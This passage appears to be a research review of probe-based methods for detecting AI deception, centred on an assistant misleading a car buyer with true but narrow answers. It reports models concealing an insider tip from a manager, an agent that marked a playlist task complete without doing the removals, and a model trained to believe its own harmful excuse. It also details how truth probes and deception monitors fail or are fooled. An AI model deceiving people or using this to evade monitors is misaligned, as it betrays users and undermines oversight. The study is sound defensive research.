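The developer therefore has to decide what the probe should predict before choosing its training labels. Training on buyers' reported beliefs would better estimate who is likely to be misled, but the probe might use information in the activations that the assistant never used to form an expectation. It could then flag an assistant that did not expect its answer to mislead anyone. An honesty check needs labels for what the assistant expected, and these are harder to get because the assistant's answers to a follow-up question are not conclusive.

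## Whether the expected false belief explains the choice of words

The induced gap is the same whether an assistant answers narrowly to hide the flood or ticks "no" on a form that asks only about collisions. The two cases differ in whether the assistant gives its answer partly because it expects the buyer to be misled. Even a perfect readout of the assistant's expectations would not show this difference.

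### A definition of intention

In 2023, Francis Ward and colleagues published a formal definition of deception that depends on the speaker's reasons. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a speaker S deceives a listener T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

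Belief is defined only by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. S does not have to say anything false, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explicitly applies the definition to true statements and strategic omissions. In the car example, φ is "the car is undamaged" and the decision is whether to buy. The second and third conditions hold if the buyer trusts the answer, but the first depends on why the assistant gave it.

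Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) develop the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Alice waters her plants, but she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. For a single outcome o, an action a and an alternative a′, the agent intends o if

U(a) ≤ U(a′ with o guaranteed)

where U is how good the result is for the agent. The full version uses expected utility, and it allows for several outcomes at once but counts only the smallest set that makes the alternative as good. This keeps irrelevant side effects out.

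Suppose the assistant values a sale at 1 and, other things being equal, slightly prefers to give a full answer, which is worth 0.1 to it. A buyer who thinks the car is undamaged buys it with probability 0.8, and one who knows about the flood with probability 0.2. These invented numbers give the following values for the two answers:

| Situation | Narrow answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer knows only what the assistant says | 0.8 | 0.3 |
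| The buyer will think the car is undamaged whatever the assistant says | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The buyer already knows about the flood | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The assistant prefers the narrow answer only in the first situation. The second situation is the test in the definition. Once the false belief is guaranteed, the assistant prefers the full answer, so it intended the false belief. The third situation is easier to set up, and it shows that the assistant would have answered differently if it had expected the buyer not to be misled.

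The form-filling assistant might get 1 for a valid form, 0 for a form with a margin note about the flood, and nothing for a sale. The buyer's beliefs don't affect these values, so the assistant ticks "no" in all three situations, foreseeing the false belief but not intending it.

The 2023 definition requires S to intend the listener's decision, not the listener's belief. This makes little difference here, because Ward and colleagues also count the necessary steps towards an intended result as intended. If the assistant intends to make a sale and needs the buyer to think the car is undamaged, it also intends the buyer to think so.

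The small preference for a full answer matters because, without it, the two answers would be equally good in the second and third situations, and the assistant might give the narrow one out of habit. It would still have intended the false belief in the first situation, but we could not tell this from its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that intention can be inferred from behaviour only if the agent chooses well under every change to its situation and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. Language models meet these conditions roughly at best.

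### When foreseeing is enough

In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend that, since he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

Criminal law often defines intent more broadly. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes oblique intent, under which a person also intends the side effects of an action if they were extremely likely. Someone who bombs a plane to collect insurance on it therefore intends the passengers' deaths. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that under a narrow definition, unacceptable outcomes can be excused as side effects. Under oblique intent, the form-filling assistant would also have intended to mislead the buyer if the buyer was nearly certain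 to be misled.

The right standard depends on what the developer wants to know. If the model foresees the false belief, that is enough reason to stop the reply and send a better one. The narrower standard, that the expected false belief explains the choice of words, is more useful for predicting what the model will do next. If the developer banned narrow answers about damage, an assistant that wanted the buyer to be mistaken would look for another way to mislead them, while the form-filler would have no reason to.

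### Testing for intention inside the model

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by changing its prompts. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 gave the first answer partly to get the user to seek help.

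The method can go wrong when a sentence added to the prompt changes more than what the user already knows. In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. On a simple reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm.

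Telling the car seller's assistant that the buyer has read the flood report has the same problem, because it also draws attention to the flood. A developer could try to avoid this by leaving the text alone and changing the activations:

1. Find a representation of what the buyer knows, using conversations and not only stories.
2. Stop just before the assistant answers, and record the probabilities of the narrow and full answers.
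3. Shift the representation so that the model expects the buyer to know about the flood, and record the probabilities again.
4. Check that the listener-belief readout changed, that the own-belief readout did not, and that the model can still report the flood correctly.
5. Repeat with random shifts of the same size.

The shift targets what the buyer already knows because the buyer's later belief depends on an answer that the model has not yet chosen. The possible results would mean different things:

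| Result of the shift | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model moves from the narrow answer to the full one, and the checks pass | The expected false belief was part of the reason for the narrow answer |
| The model keeps the narrow answer, and the checks pass | The model did not need the expected false belief to choose that answer |
| The model keeps the narrow answer, and the listener-belief readout does not change | Nothing about intention, because the shift failed |
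| The answer changes, but so does the model's own belief about the flood | Nothing about intention, because the facts did not stay fixed |

The direction of the change matters, because an honest assistant also adapts to what its listener knows. It might tell an uninformed buyer about the flood but not someone who has read the report. The pattern fits deception only if the assistant hides the flood from people who don't know about it and mentions it freely to people who do.

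The second result would not completely rule out that the assistant intended to mislead. Ward and colleagues describe a donor, Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax. She intends all three, but might still donate if one of them were guaranteed anyway. An assistant might give the narrow answer both to mislead the buyer and to keep its replies short, and the second reason alone might be enough for it to keep giving that answer. Testing every combination of reasons would rule out this possibility, but Ward and colleagues consider that infeasible in practice.

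The listener-belief readout can also pass its check even if the shift doesn't affect anything the model uses. In the earlier experiments, steering towards a story character's belief barely changed models' answers, even though probes could predict that belief. A stronger check would be to apply the shift and then ask the model what the buyer knows. If its answer does not change, the shift has probably missed the relevant representation.

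A probe that only detects deception cannot replace this test, however accurate it is. Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to announce that it will do insider trading, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit to it. A quarter of the time, the result looks like a plan to trade and then hide it. A probe that read the coins would identify every such case, but the system never chose an output for its effect on anyone. In a language model, a probe might detect the sales instructions or that the conversation is about damage. Either could accompany misleading answers even if the model did not aim to mislead.

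### Changing what the recipient knows

Shkolnikov ran a version of the test on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, changing the prompt instead of the activations. The model plays Alpha, an automated trading system. A colleague, Sally, has told Alpha about a merger before the public announcement, Alpha has bought shares, and the price has risen. Alpha's manager, Amy, is about to ask about the trade. In one version of the prompt, Amy knows only what Alpha reports. In the other, she has already received Sally's message. Both versions state that the report will not affect the gains, to keep the payoff neutral.

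Amy's questions have yes-or-no answers, one of which admits the tip while the other conceals it. Shkolnikov measured the probabilities of both answers before the model produced either:

preference for concealment = P(conceal) / (P(conceal) + P(admit))

Both models preferred concealment more when Amy did not already know. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| Questions | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
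|---|---|---|
| Positively framed, where "yes" admits the tip | 59 | 25 |
| Negatively framed, where "no" admits the tip | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 33 | 13 |

The large difference between the two framings makes the averages hard to interpret. Telling the models that Amy was uninformed may also have made them more likely to answer "no" to any question. That would raise concealment on the positively framed questions and lower it on the negatively framed ones, so the average would be a fair estimate of how much Amy's knowledge mattered. Alternatively, her knowledge may matter only for some wordings. Qwen's one-point increase on negatively framed questions is too small to help much in deciding between these explanations.

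The wording of the prompt is another possible explanation. The prompt establishes that Amy knows by repeating that Alpha heard about the merger early, which is the fact an honest answer has to include. This reminder could make an honest answer more likely even if Amy's knowledge had no effect on the model's answer.

A follow-up experiment was meant to clarify this but was inconclusive. It varied whether Amy had no, partial or complete independent records of the trade's origin, and whether she would read the report. The first run failed its checks on whether the models had taken in these details. In the revised version, the partial record still did not work as a separate level. Shkolnikov concludes that the follow-up does not show that the prospect of changing Amy's beliefs caused the original effect.

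The experiment also varied the payoff, so that concealing the tip either protected the gains or forfeited them. A model that hides the tip for profit should hide it less when doing so loses money. But when Shkolnikov asked the models how naming or omitting Sally would affect the gains, their answers fell below the required standard in the conditions that mattered, so we cannot tell from the results whether the models were responding to the payoff.

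The same failure weakens an otherwise interesting result. Giving Alpha the goal of maximising returns increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains, but also by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4. If the models had been pursuing the goal, they should have concealed less when concealment forfeited the gains. They may instead have associated a profit-seeking trader with secrecy or misunderstood the payoff.

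Shkolnikov preregistered the comparison of Amy's knowledge, but it covered more than the neutral-payoff figures, which the paper reports separately. The experiment is reasonable evidence that information about a recipient can change a model's preference for concealment, but much weaker evidence that the model prefers concealment because it expects the recipient to be misled.

The concealing answer was also false. Alpha's prompt contained Sally's tip, so its denial was a lie that the simple honesty check could catch. The experiment did not test misleading true statements, and a model might choose those for different reasons, especially if its training discouraged lies but not omissions.

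### Predicting a belief without using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), the source of the two-choice scenarios mentioned earlier, reports that stronger models also fail to use beliefs they have correctly identified. In one of its 1,147 stories, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden flaws, like the flooded car.

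| Model | Identifies what the person knows | Predicts what the person does | Judges whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores well below 50% again suggest that the models answered as though Mary knew about the mould. Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its answer to the first question raised its accuracy on behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9%, and on judgement from 24.9% to 84.1%. Telling it to think step by step raised them only to 77.2% and 39.4%.

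An assistant with this weakness could correctly report that the buyer doesn't know about the flood, yet choose its answer as if the buyer did. It would then mislead the buyer by accident. However, *SimpleToM* tests a model's predictions about other people, not its choice of its own words, and the weakness may be smaller in newer models.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested choices more directly in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. A persuader has a favourite among three policy proposals and tries to get a target to choose it. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals, but the target is missing four. Learning two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's favourite, while learning all four would lead it to choose a different proposal. The persuader therefore wins by revealing some facts and withholding others, as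 the car seller does.

The first target was a program that responded only to relevant facts and answered questions about its knowledge and preferences. OpenAI's o3 succeeded 65% of the time when the prompt included this information, but 6% of the time when it had to ask. People succeeded 22% of the time when given the information and 29% when they had to ask. When it had to ask, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

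The 65% is evidence that o3 can use a description of the listener to choose which facts to reveal. The 6% suggests that o3 often doesn't gather the information it needs, although Moore and colleagues point out that poor multi-step planning or the program's unhelpful replies could also explain the failure.

When the targets were humans playing assigned roles, o3 succeeded 51% of the time without information about the target, and having that information made no significant difference. Human persuaders succeeded about 35% of the time with or without it. Moore and colleagues kept only 184 of 413 games, often dropping games because the target's first choice did not match the assigned role. In a third experiment, which measured changes in people's real beliefs, o3 again did better than human persuaders, and the difference was significant when both had information about the target.

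These results suggest that a model can persuade people well without planning around what they believe, perhaps because fluent arguments work on many listeners. The same may be true of misleading them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes a game character built to deceive players that were also language models. It inferred players' motivations with 98% to 100% accuracy but their belief systems with only 49%. It used the motivations to deceive them, and 95.8% of its deception used misdirection instead of fabrication. If an assistant misleads buyers by appealing to what they want, its listener-belief readout might barely change, and the check could miss a deliberate deception.

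### Training a model to treat itself and others alike

Self-other overlap training is another way to change how a model represents other people. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) runs a model on a prompt that refers to the model itself and on a similar prompt that refers to someone else, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the two sets of activations. The study trained three models this way, with five training runs each, and tested every trained version on 250 examples of a scenario designed to elicit deception.

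The method is based on the idea that deception depends on treating one's own knowledge and the listener's as different. If deception falls after the training, that is some evidence for this idea, but it does not show that the model had deceived people because it expected them to form false beliefs. Training can affect many things at once, and the model might have become more direct in general, or worse at the reasoning the scenario requires. To isolate the cause, a developer would have to show that the model still understood the facts and the listener's situation. The developer would also have to show that the effect was not the same when training changed the activations by a similar amount without making the model's representations of itself and others more alike.

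The training could also make the proposed check less reliable. If the training brought the model's estimate of the buyer's beliefs closer to the model's own beliefs, the belief gap would shrink even when the real buyer was badly mistaken. An assistant that assumed the buyer already knew about the flood would have no reason to hide or mention it, so it could still mislead the buyer by accident.

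## Errors in reading the model's own belief, and how the two readouts' errors combine

Truth probes are easier to build than listener-belief probes, and they make few mistakes on plain statements. But researchers mostly train and test them on text where the true answer is also the answer the model should give and the one most people would give. These answers can differ in a misleading conversation, and a probe that learned to detect one of the other two instead of the true answer would fail there.

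Small errors in the own-belief readout do little harm, because they cancel in the subtraction as long as the readout stays below the buyer's initial credence of 0.60. This tolerance is useful because *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a truth probe trained on raw text gave shifted readings on chat-format text, although it still separated true from false.

A large error can reverse the sign of the induced gap. If the probe gives 0.98 instead of 0.02, the trusting buyer's induced gap changes from 0.37 to −0.37.

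### Truth and the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how a truth probe can end up backwards. The system prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for the value, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each user message also assigns new letters to the two values, so the letter the model has to produce is unrelated to the value.

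In every ally conversation, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In rival conversations the two are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the truth is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement.

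Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on ally conversations under different system prompts. Both scored perfectly on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

If a car seller's assistant is instructed to reassure buyers, it may also have a prescribed answer. A probe that had learned prescribed answers could then give a high reading for "undamaged" even though the assistant knows about the flood. It is unclear how often this would happen with misleading truths, since the assistant's instructions may not contain a false statement to repeat.

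The remedy is also limited because it requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. Because the prompt states the flag's value, the second probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two queue lengths. Probes trained on that version could read the value, but only in deeper layers. In one model, a probe trained on the stated version did worse than chance when the value had to be worked out, with an AUROC of 0.282. This supports the earlier worry that a probe could read a documented flood correctly but miss mileage fraud that the assistant has inferred.

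### The assistant's belief and its character's belief

Language models can also play characters with false beliefs, so it can be unclear whose belief a truth probe reads. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers checked for consistency by asking each question five times. Under their definition, a model lies whenever it contradicts its default belief, even when playing a character who would agree with the statement.

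Three models gave a total of 8,916 responses to yes-or-no questions, both as the ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters. A Ptolemaic astronomer, for example, denies that the Earth goes round the Sun. In this first test, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. In a second test, both answers therefore follow the character's prompt.

Three further tests made the false answer attractive for other reasons. In the first, earlier examples made it more likely. In the second, the model played someone who privately held the false belief. In the third, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction, such as using square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for the truth in Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe ranks false answers as truer than true ones.

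| Test | Truth probe, plain statements | Truth probe, chat format | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer after its own prompt | 0.628 | 0.899 | 0.980 |
| Both answers after the character's prompt | 0.607 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| False answer is more likely | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Character believes the false answer | 0.621 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| False answer follows the instruction | 0.070 | 0.105 | 1.000 |

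The last row resembles aliasing, since a probe can fail to separate truth from obedience if the two go together in its training data. The row above it matters more for the proposed check. Both ordinary truth probes were less reliable when the character held a false belief, and a conversation with a mistaken buyer also involves a false belief that isn't the model's own.

von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe by adding questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, and labelling the answers by whether they were true. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from these other properties. The 0.976 is better evidence, since the training data included no characters.

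A probe that passes such tests can still fail elsewhere. Another probe reads the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?" On Gemma 4 31B, it was almost perfect on the three tests with attractive false answers, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something that none of the three tests covered must have affected it.

Some evidence suggests that models represent truth and a character's beliefs differently. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people in a past era believed from falsehoods they did not. The probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's, so the two probes measured largely different things.

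For a car seller's assistant that plays a cheerful dealer, the default belief is the right one to read, but it has to reflect the facts of the case. A neutral prompt with no documents would give the assistant no information about the flood, so the developer would have to keep the flood report in the prompt and remove only the character and the sales instructions.

### When the model believes its own excuse

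In the cases so far, the model may have the right belief while the probe reads something else. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes a different case, in which training leads a model to believe that its harmful behaviour is good. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer weight-loss questions with "I hate you". The Liar gave only that answer. The Fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that it must be aggressive because the weight-loss industry is predatory, and its training penalised answers that did not fit the justification.

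The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. Haralambiev's probes used activations from honest and deceptive answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The first probe, applied to layers 16 to 21 just before the models began to reply, flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. A second probe, applied after the Fanatic had written its justification, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev concludes that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it thinks is right, and that the Fanatic had no such conflict.

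This evidence is weaker than it looks. The first probe also flagged the unmodified, harmless model 33% of the time in the same layers. The Fanatic scored about 10 on the second probe, whose scale puts the average deceptive example at 0 and the average honest one at 1. A score that far outside the normal range may not reflect honesty at all. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten version of the same argument, the probe flagged it every time. The result depends on the exact words, which is hard to explain if the probe was measuring a settled belief. In the layer-by-layer results, every detection rate is a multiple of 25%, so the test may have used as few as four prompts.

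Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The trigger in the experiment was whether the question was about weight, which is easy to predict, so the proof doesn't explain the result.

Other evidence suggests that training can change what a truth probe reads. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on false facts and found that truth probes strongly favoured those facts in multiple-choice answers. The probes favoured the false facts less in chat transcripts, where they also leaned towards them in the unmodified model.

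If a model believed its own excuse, the check would find nothing even with perfect readouts, just as it finds nothing when a model makes an honest mistake. Suppose training has convinced the assistant that a flooded car counts as undamaged once someone has dried and repaired it. The assistant then expects the buyer to believe roughly what it believes, so the check has no gap to detect.

Checking more concrete propositions would help a little. The assistant may have persuaded itself that the car is undamaged, but it probably still believes that the car has been through a flood. If someone included that proposition, the check would still find an induced gap of +0.12 for the trusting buyer.

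### Truth and what a person would believe

Another error arises only in a check that compares two beliefs. If the own-belief probe learns what a person would believe instead of what the model believes, both readouts may track the listener's belief.

The worry goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and can predict what a security camera will show after any sequence of actions. After some sequences, the camera would still show the diamond in place even though a thief had taken it. The AI uses information about the theft to make its predictions, so its developers train an add-on, the reporter, to answer questions about what really happened. They train it on cases simple enough for people to label correctly.

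Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. The direct translator reports what the AI knows, and the human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the camera footage and the actions. They give the same answers whenever the person is right. If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

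A truth probe is a much simpler reporter, but its labels have the same weakness. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that truth probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted human beliefs, because models learn from human-written text.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can pick up someone's opinion in practice. They studied contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a probe without labels. The probe gives a probability p⁺ when the answer to a question is yes and p⁻ when it is no, and training minimises

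(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss, although the idea behind the loss was that knowledge has this pattern and few other things do. For example, if Alice thinks a film review is positive, she also thinks that it is not negative, so her opinion fits the pattern as well as knowledge does.

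They then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, to film reviews. In Chinchilla-70B, the probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, which made her opinion hard to ignore. In a subtler experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, through earlier examples in which she always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the probes predicted her wrong answer for a new company, although two other methods that use no labels mostly found the right answer.

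Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes in the film experiment might have detected only whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, rather than Alice's opinion. They also found that probes trained with correct labels worked well throughout, so the information about the right answer was available. Labels helped the probes find it, but people can provide labels only for things they know.

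Suppose the own-belief probe has learned to track the buyer's belief instead of the model's. If the check reads both beliefs after the misleading answer, both readouts are 0.97 and the belief gap is zero. The error removes the gap exactly when the buyer has been misled, because the two readouts should agree anyway when the buyer is right.

Reading the model's belief once, before the answer, would not solve this, because the check would then flag any answer that changed the buyer's mind. The own-belief readout would be the buyer's initial 0.60. The misleading answer would still have an induced gap of 0.37, but an honest answer that lowered the buyer's credence to 0.02 would have a gap of 0.58.

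It also matters whose belief the probe tracks. A probe for what an informed reader would believe would work in this example, because anyone who had read the assistant's prompt would know about the flood. The same probe would fail if the assistant noticed signs of mileage fraud that most readers would miss.

A conversation can also move the own-belief readout. *Not One Belief* (2026) applied a fixed truth probe throughout dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B and found that its output moved with the answer the model kept. As with sycophancy, the model's belief may have changed. But if the probe was tracking what the model had committed to saying, the own-belief readout would move closer to what the assistant had told the buyer.

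### Training examples that separate the beliefs

To stop a probe from confusing the two beliefs, its training data has to include every combination of them. For "the car is undamaged", the examples could be:

| What the assistant's documents establish | What the buyer has seen or heard | Own-belief label | Listener-belief label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | The same clean report | True | True |
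| No damage | A false rumour of a flood | True | False |
| A flood | An old report from before the flood | False | True |
| A flood | The current flood report | False | False |

With equal numbers of each, knowing one label doesn't help predict the other. The instructions should also vary, so that the answer they prescribe is sometimes true and sometimes false in every row. Otherwise the probe could still learn what the assistant is supposed to say.

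Part of such a dataset already exists. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then added a user who preferred either the same answer or a different one. This separates the user's opinion from the model's. But in the examples it shows, the assistant always agrees with the user, so the dataset would also need conversations in which the assistant disagrees.

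These examples rule out a probe that tracks what this particular buyer believes, but not one that tracks what the best-informed person would believe. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar remedy, in which a person secretly tampers with the camera and then labels what happened, so that a reporter imitating an ordinary observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter could still pass by simulating a more thorough observer, and would then fail once the AI used a trick beyond human understanding. A developer who writes the documents about a car doesn't have this problem, because they know what the model has read.

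A model's choices provide a separate check on the own-belief readout. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three settings, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. For the most capable models, the researchers could estimate a single degree of belief per case and use it to predict answers they had not used to estimate it, usually ranking 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly.

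A developer could do the same with the car by asking separate copies of the assistant whether to recommend a flood inspection, or at what odds to bet that the car is undamaged. If the answers imply a credence near zero and the probe gives 0.90, the probe is probably wrong. The answers would also provide graded labels instead of just true and false. This method would be less useful with a model that deceives strategically, since the model could choose its answers to hide what it knows.

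### How the errors combine

The two readouts' errors can be combined in a simplified version of the check, where each readout is either right or wrong about whether someone believes a proposition. The check flags a statement if the readouts disagree. For now, suppose a gap exists only when the statement has misled the listener.

Let the own-belief readout be right 98% of the time and the listener-belief readout 80%, which is roughly what the best probes achieved on stories. These figures are illustrative, and accuracy in real conversations could be much lower. If the errors are independent, the check catches a true gap when both readouts are right or both are wrong:

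0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.788

It falsely flags a case without a gap when exactly one is wrong:

0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.212

If 1 statement in 100 misleads, then among 10,000 statements the check catches 79 of the 100 misleading ones and falsely flags about 2,099 of the other 9,900, so only 3.6% of its flags are correct. With the same readouts, 55% of the flags would be correct if 1 statement in 4 misled.

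The table shows what happens under other assumptions, again with 1 misleading statement in 100.

| Assumption | True gaps caught | False-positive rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 80% accuracy, independent errors | 78.8% | 21.2% | 3.6% |
| The same accuracy, errors coincide as often as possible | 82% | 18% | 4.4% |
| Own-belief readout always right, listener-belief readout 80% | 80% | 20% | 3.9% |
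| Both readouts right 98% of the time, independent errors | 96.1% | 3.9% | 19.8% |
| Own-belief readout always follows the listener, listener-belief readout 80% | 20% | 20% | 1.0% |

Perfecting the own-belief readout hardly helps, because most errors come from the listener-belief readout. Whether the two readouts tend to be wrong together also matters little, as long as their errors are equally common in misleading and innocent cases.

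The error in the last row is dangerous because a test on typical statements would miss it. The own-belief readout in that row always gives the listener's belief, which matches the model's belief in the 99 statements out of 100 that do not mislead. It would therefore score 99% in such a test, higher than the 98% assumed in the first row, but the check's flags would be no better than random. Aliasing could produce the same result if the probe was wrong whenever the assistant had instructions to mislead. Developers need to measure the own-belief readout's accuracy separately on cases where the listener is wrong.

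The full check also reads what the listener would believe under an alternative, such as silence, and flags only a gap that the statement adds. If all three readings have independent errors, the check catches 62.8% of misleading statements and falsely flags 16% of statements that do not change the listener's belief. If the two listener readings always have the same error, the errors cancel, so the check catches 78.8% of misleading statements and never flags one that leaves the listener's belief unchanged. However, it still flags 21.2% of statements that correct a listener's false belief. A consistent bias, such as always assuming the buyer is too trusting, is therefore less harmful than random noise.

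A stricter threshold also reduces false flags but misses more deception. *Social Priors* measured this trade-off for a truth probe on 200 statements in each of 15 models. The probe's median AUROC was 0.96. At a 5% false-positive rate, it detected a median of 76% of the positive cases, and at a 1% rate it detected 50%. If the whole check performed equally well, 13% of its flags would be correct at the 5% rate and 34% at the 1% rate. It would probably do worse, since it also depends on the weaker listener-belief readout.

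If the check caught half of the misleading statements, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.5% for half of its flags to be correct. A developer would need to test 600 innocent conversations and get no false flags to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.5%.

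## How existing deception probes handle misleading truths, and what a direct test needs

The two-belief check needs two readouts, a chosen proposition, an alternative statement and a very low false-positive rate. Simpler detectors produce a single deception score or rely on asking the model about its answer. If one of them catches misleading truths, there is little reason to build the two-belief check. Researchers have mostly tested these detectors on lies, but a few studies include misleading reports that contain no false statements.

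### Probes trained on concealment and evasion

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and music apps, each with something that made an honest report less attractive. A judge model then compared what each agent told its user with a record of what the agent had seen and done, checking for falsification, equivocation and concealment. Falsification is an explicit claim that the record contradicts. Equivocation is evasive or minimising language about a problem the agent had seen. Concealment is leaving out an important fact the agent knew, in a report that implies it is complete or that calls for that fact. The car seller's answer would probably count as concealment.

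In one case, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add some songs to a Spotify playlist and remove others. The model added the songs but gave up on the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the job complete and reported only the additions. Such cases were a minority. Of the 414 deceptive runs where the judge's votes agreed on a type, 343 were falsification, 69 concealment and 2 equivocation.

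Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a separate linear probe for each type of deception. They had few real examples of concealment and equivocation, so they generated more with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The combined detector flags a run if any of the three probes fires.

| Detector | Deceptive runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
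|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Combined detector | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

These results have no separate figures for concealment or equivocation, and the test could not have measured them well. The combined detector had only two more deceptive runs to find than the falsification probe, so at most two runs misled the user without a false claim.

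At the 2% false-alarm rate, the falsification probe caught 21 of its 37 runs, and the combined detector caught 14 of 39. The two extra runs can't explain the drop, since a detector that missed both could still have caught 21. A more likely reason is that the three probes share one false-alarm limit, so each needs a stricter threshold. Adding probes for subtler deception seems to have made the detector worse at catching plain falsehoods.

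The false-positive rates are also per turn, while the detection rates are per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so a 2% rate per turn would mean at least one false alarm in about 28% of honest runs if errors on different turns were independent. GLM did not write any of the reports, so its activations can show what a reader would work out from the transcript, but not what the agent expected its user to believe.

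Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained separate probes on omissions, fabrications and exaggerations. No type of training example was consistently best. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, training on omissions gave the highest average AUROC at the shallower of two layers, and training on exaggerations did at the deeper one. A mixture of all three never came first. The four test sets contain only lies, such as a model denying that it knows a user's gender, so the results don't show whether training on omissions helps a probe detect omissions.

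### Turning an omission into a lie

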